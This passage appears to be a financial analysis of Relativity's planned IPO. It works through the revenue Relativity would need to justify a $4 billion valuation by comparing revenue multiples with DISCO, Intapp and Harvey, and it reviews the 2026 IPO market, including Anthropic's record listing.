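Clio, which sells software for managing law firms, raised $500 million in 2025 and is valued at $5 billion. In March, *Relativity files for IPO* predicted that Clio and other highly valued legal technology companies would watch Relativity's offering closely. It listed Legora and Everlaw, Relativity's direct rival, among those worth at least $1 billion.

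The order in which these companies list could affect what investors will pay for their shares. If Relativity goes first, its share price will become a reference point for the others. If Harvey goes first, investors will be able to compare Relativity with a younger company that is growing much faster, and they may offer less for Relativity's shares. But a strong debut by Harvey could also draw new investors to legal technology, so it is hard to say which order would be better for Relativity's owners.

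### What revenue would make Relativity worth $4 billion?

Press reports in March put Relativity's possible value at about $4 billion. The revenue Relativity would need to justify that valuation depends almost entirely on which company investors compare it with.

The calculation divides $4 billion by each company's multiple. For DISCO and Intapp, yearly revenue is the latest quarter's revenue times four. For DISCO:

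45.34 × 4 = $181.4 million of revenue

391.5 / 181.4 ≈ 2.16

4,000 / 2.16 ≈ $1,850 million

Intapp's multiple is about 5.35. Harvey's is at most 38.75, since its recurring revenue is somewhat above $400 million.

If the $4 billion is the value of Relativity's shares alone, adding its $720 million loan brings the value of the business to $4.72 billion. The last column of the table shows the revenue Relativity would need in that case.

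| Comparison | Revenue multiple | Revenue needed if the business is worth $4 billion | Revenue needed if the shares are worth $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 2.16 | $1.85 billion | $2.19 billion |
| Intapp | 5.35 | $750 million | $880 million |
| Harvey | 38.75 | $103 million | $122 million |

The loan raises the required revenue by 18% in every row. A stricter comparison would also subtract the other companies' cash, since a buyer of Intapp's shares gets a claim on its $147.7 million as well as on its software. That lowers Intapp's multiple to about 5.13 and raises the revenue Relativity would need to about $920 million. Relativity's own cash, which it has not disclosed, would lower that figure.

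Selling new shares would also lower the revenue Relativity needs. If the $4 billion included $750 million raised in the offering, that cash would offset the loan, and Relativity would need about $775 million in revenue at Intapp's lower multiple.

Relativity's research budget suggests revenue of very roughly $490 million to $850 million. At Intapp's multiple of 5.35 times revenue, the business would be worth between $2.6 billion and $4.5 billion, or between $1.9 billion and $3.8 billion after subtracting the loan. At DISCO's multiple, it would be worth at most $1.8 billion. A $4 billion valuation is therefore plausible if investors apply a multiple like Intapp's, but not one like DISCO's.

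Relativity resembles DISCO in what it sells, but it is several times larger and, according to Artificial Lawyer, profitable. A profitable company normally deserves a higher multiple than one that loses 24 cents on each dollar of revenue. The multiple can be split into two parts:

value / revenue = (profit / revenue) × (value / profit)

If a company keeps 25 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue and investors pay $20 for each dollar of profit, the company is valued at 5 times its revenue. If its margin fell to 15%, that multiple would fall to 3 unless investors expected the profit to recover. The cost of Relativity's bundled AI could therefore greatly affect its valuation. Investors also pay more for each dollar of profit when a company grows faster.

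Harvey's multiple is a poor guide to Relativity's value because it would make Relativity worth at least $19 billion, far more than anyone has suggested.

### The IPO market in 2026

The timing of Relativity's planned listing looked bad in March. Software shares had not fully recovered from the selloff linked to Anthropic's legal plug-in, and the US-Israeli war on Iran had begun less than three weeks before Relativity's announcement. Axios called it a "particularly odd time to try" a software listing. An investor in subscription software told Axios that any software company going public in the next six months faced a "very rough road".

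The wider market then had an excellent spring. Companies raised roughly $137 billion in the first half of the year, according to Chittum's *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?* (2026). SpaceX raised $75 billion of that in June, a record at the time. Law360's *Blockbuster IPOs Bolster Capital Markets In First Half* (2026) reports that lawyers who work on offerings had expected a weaker year, but that investors favoured some industries over others.

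By 8 September the total had reached a record $146 billion, or $71 billion without SpaceX. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) attributed this partly to enormous spending on AI and good returns on recent IPOs. Renaissance's index of newly listed companies had risen 15% since January, more than the S&P 500. The firm expected 40 to 70 more sizeable offerings by the end of the year.

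That forecast soon looked optimistic. In September, SoftBank's energy business SB Energy and the nuclear company Holtec put off their listings after investors balked, Goswami reports. Oura pulled its offering hours before it was due to set a price.

Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Chittum that companies had withdrawn because they would not accept a lower price than they had hoped for, not because their businesses were bad. SB Energy fits that explanation. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $50 billion, about 235 times its 2025 revenue of $213 million. Its large order backlog might eventually have justified the price, but investors would have had to trust that it could build everything it had promised.

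Only nine companies went public in October, and seven of them developed medicines or did related work, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. The first three offerings planned for November were also in health care. By 10 November there had been 121 IPOs in 2026, 36% fewer than a year earlier. Despite record fundraising, the year was on course to have the fewest IPOs since 2023.

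### A few giants and everyone else

Anthropic's listing in November widened this gap. Anthropic (2026) announced that it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including 147 million extra shares that its underwriters had an option to buy. That comes to $93.5 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, which excludes the extra shares but still beats SpaceX's record.

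Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors bought the shares despite the company's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of roughly $16.3 billion. But that revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, which is faster growth than any ordinary software company can offer.

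Companies that supply the AI industry have had mixed results. The data centre operator Csquare, which listed in July, increased its third-quarter revenue by 25.6% to $302.3 million. Its net loss nearly tripled to $88.1 million, partly because of IPO costs, according to Sanders (2026) in *Csquare (NYSE: CSQR) revenue jumps 25.6% but IPO costs widen its net loss*. SB Energy and Holtec, which hoped to benefit from AI's need for electricity, could not complete their offerings in September.

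None of the prominent listings of 2026 is a good comparison for Relativity, a mature company that sells software to other businesses. Anthropic also sells software, but its size and growth are too different. Renaissance Capital expects companies including Canva, which makes design software, to list in 2027. Until a company more like Relativity lists, the share prices of Intapp and DISCO are a better guide to what investors might pay for it than the record totals.

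A large, successful IPO can help smaller companies go public. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital argued before Anthropic's debut that investors who make money on one IPO put it into the next, and that the effect could last into 2027. But a fund that has just bought a large stake in Anthropic may have less cash for a $750 million offering by Relativity.

In early December, Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore was cautiously positive and expected more listings from companies that provide power and services to data centres, according to *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Grippi thought cloud companies that had not yet listed had only delayed listing, but might look for other funding if share prices stayed volatile. The report does not make clear whether "cloud companies" includes business software companies or only those that rent out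 computing power.

Grippi also said that SpaceX had set aside 20% of its offering for individual investors and Anthropic about 15%. Grippi expects 5% to 10% to become normal. Relativity might find it harder to attract individual investors, because most people have never heard of e-discovery.

### Was March an odd time to file?

Axios cited a sceptical investor who expected any software company to struggle to list within six months, but also cited bankers who made an exception for companies with their own data, growing use of AI and customers who stayed.

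The investor's six-month forecast was more accurate. By late September Relativity had not listed, and better-known companies were postponing their listings. The record sums raised in the spring are weak evidence against this view, because more than half the money went to one rocket company.

The share prices of some companies that were already public have given the bankers' view some support. Intapp, which has growing AI sales and customers who spend more each year, now trades at more than twice its lowest price of the past 12 months. DISCO has also more than doubled from its low, although it still loses money. But buying a large part of a newly listed company takes more confidence than buying a few Intapp shares, which can be sold the next day. No IPO has yet shown that the bankers were right about new listings.

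Filing and selling shares are separate decisions, though both views treat them as nearly the same. Relativity could start the review during a slump and hope prices would improve by the time it finished, so filing in March was much less odd than selling shares then would have been.

Waiting seems to have helped Relativity so far. Intapp's average share price over the 200 trading days to late October was $30.28, which values the company at about 3.6 times its current revenue. At that multiple, a company with revenue of $750 million would be worth about $2.7 billion, compared with $4 billion at the multiple implied by Intapp's late-November price. Relativity's owners would have had good reason to refuse the lower valuation, since Silver Lake invested in 2021 at a valuation of about $3.6 billion.
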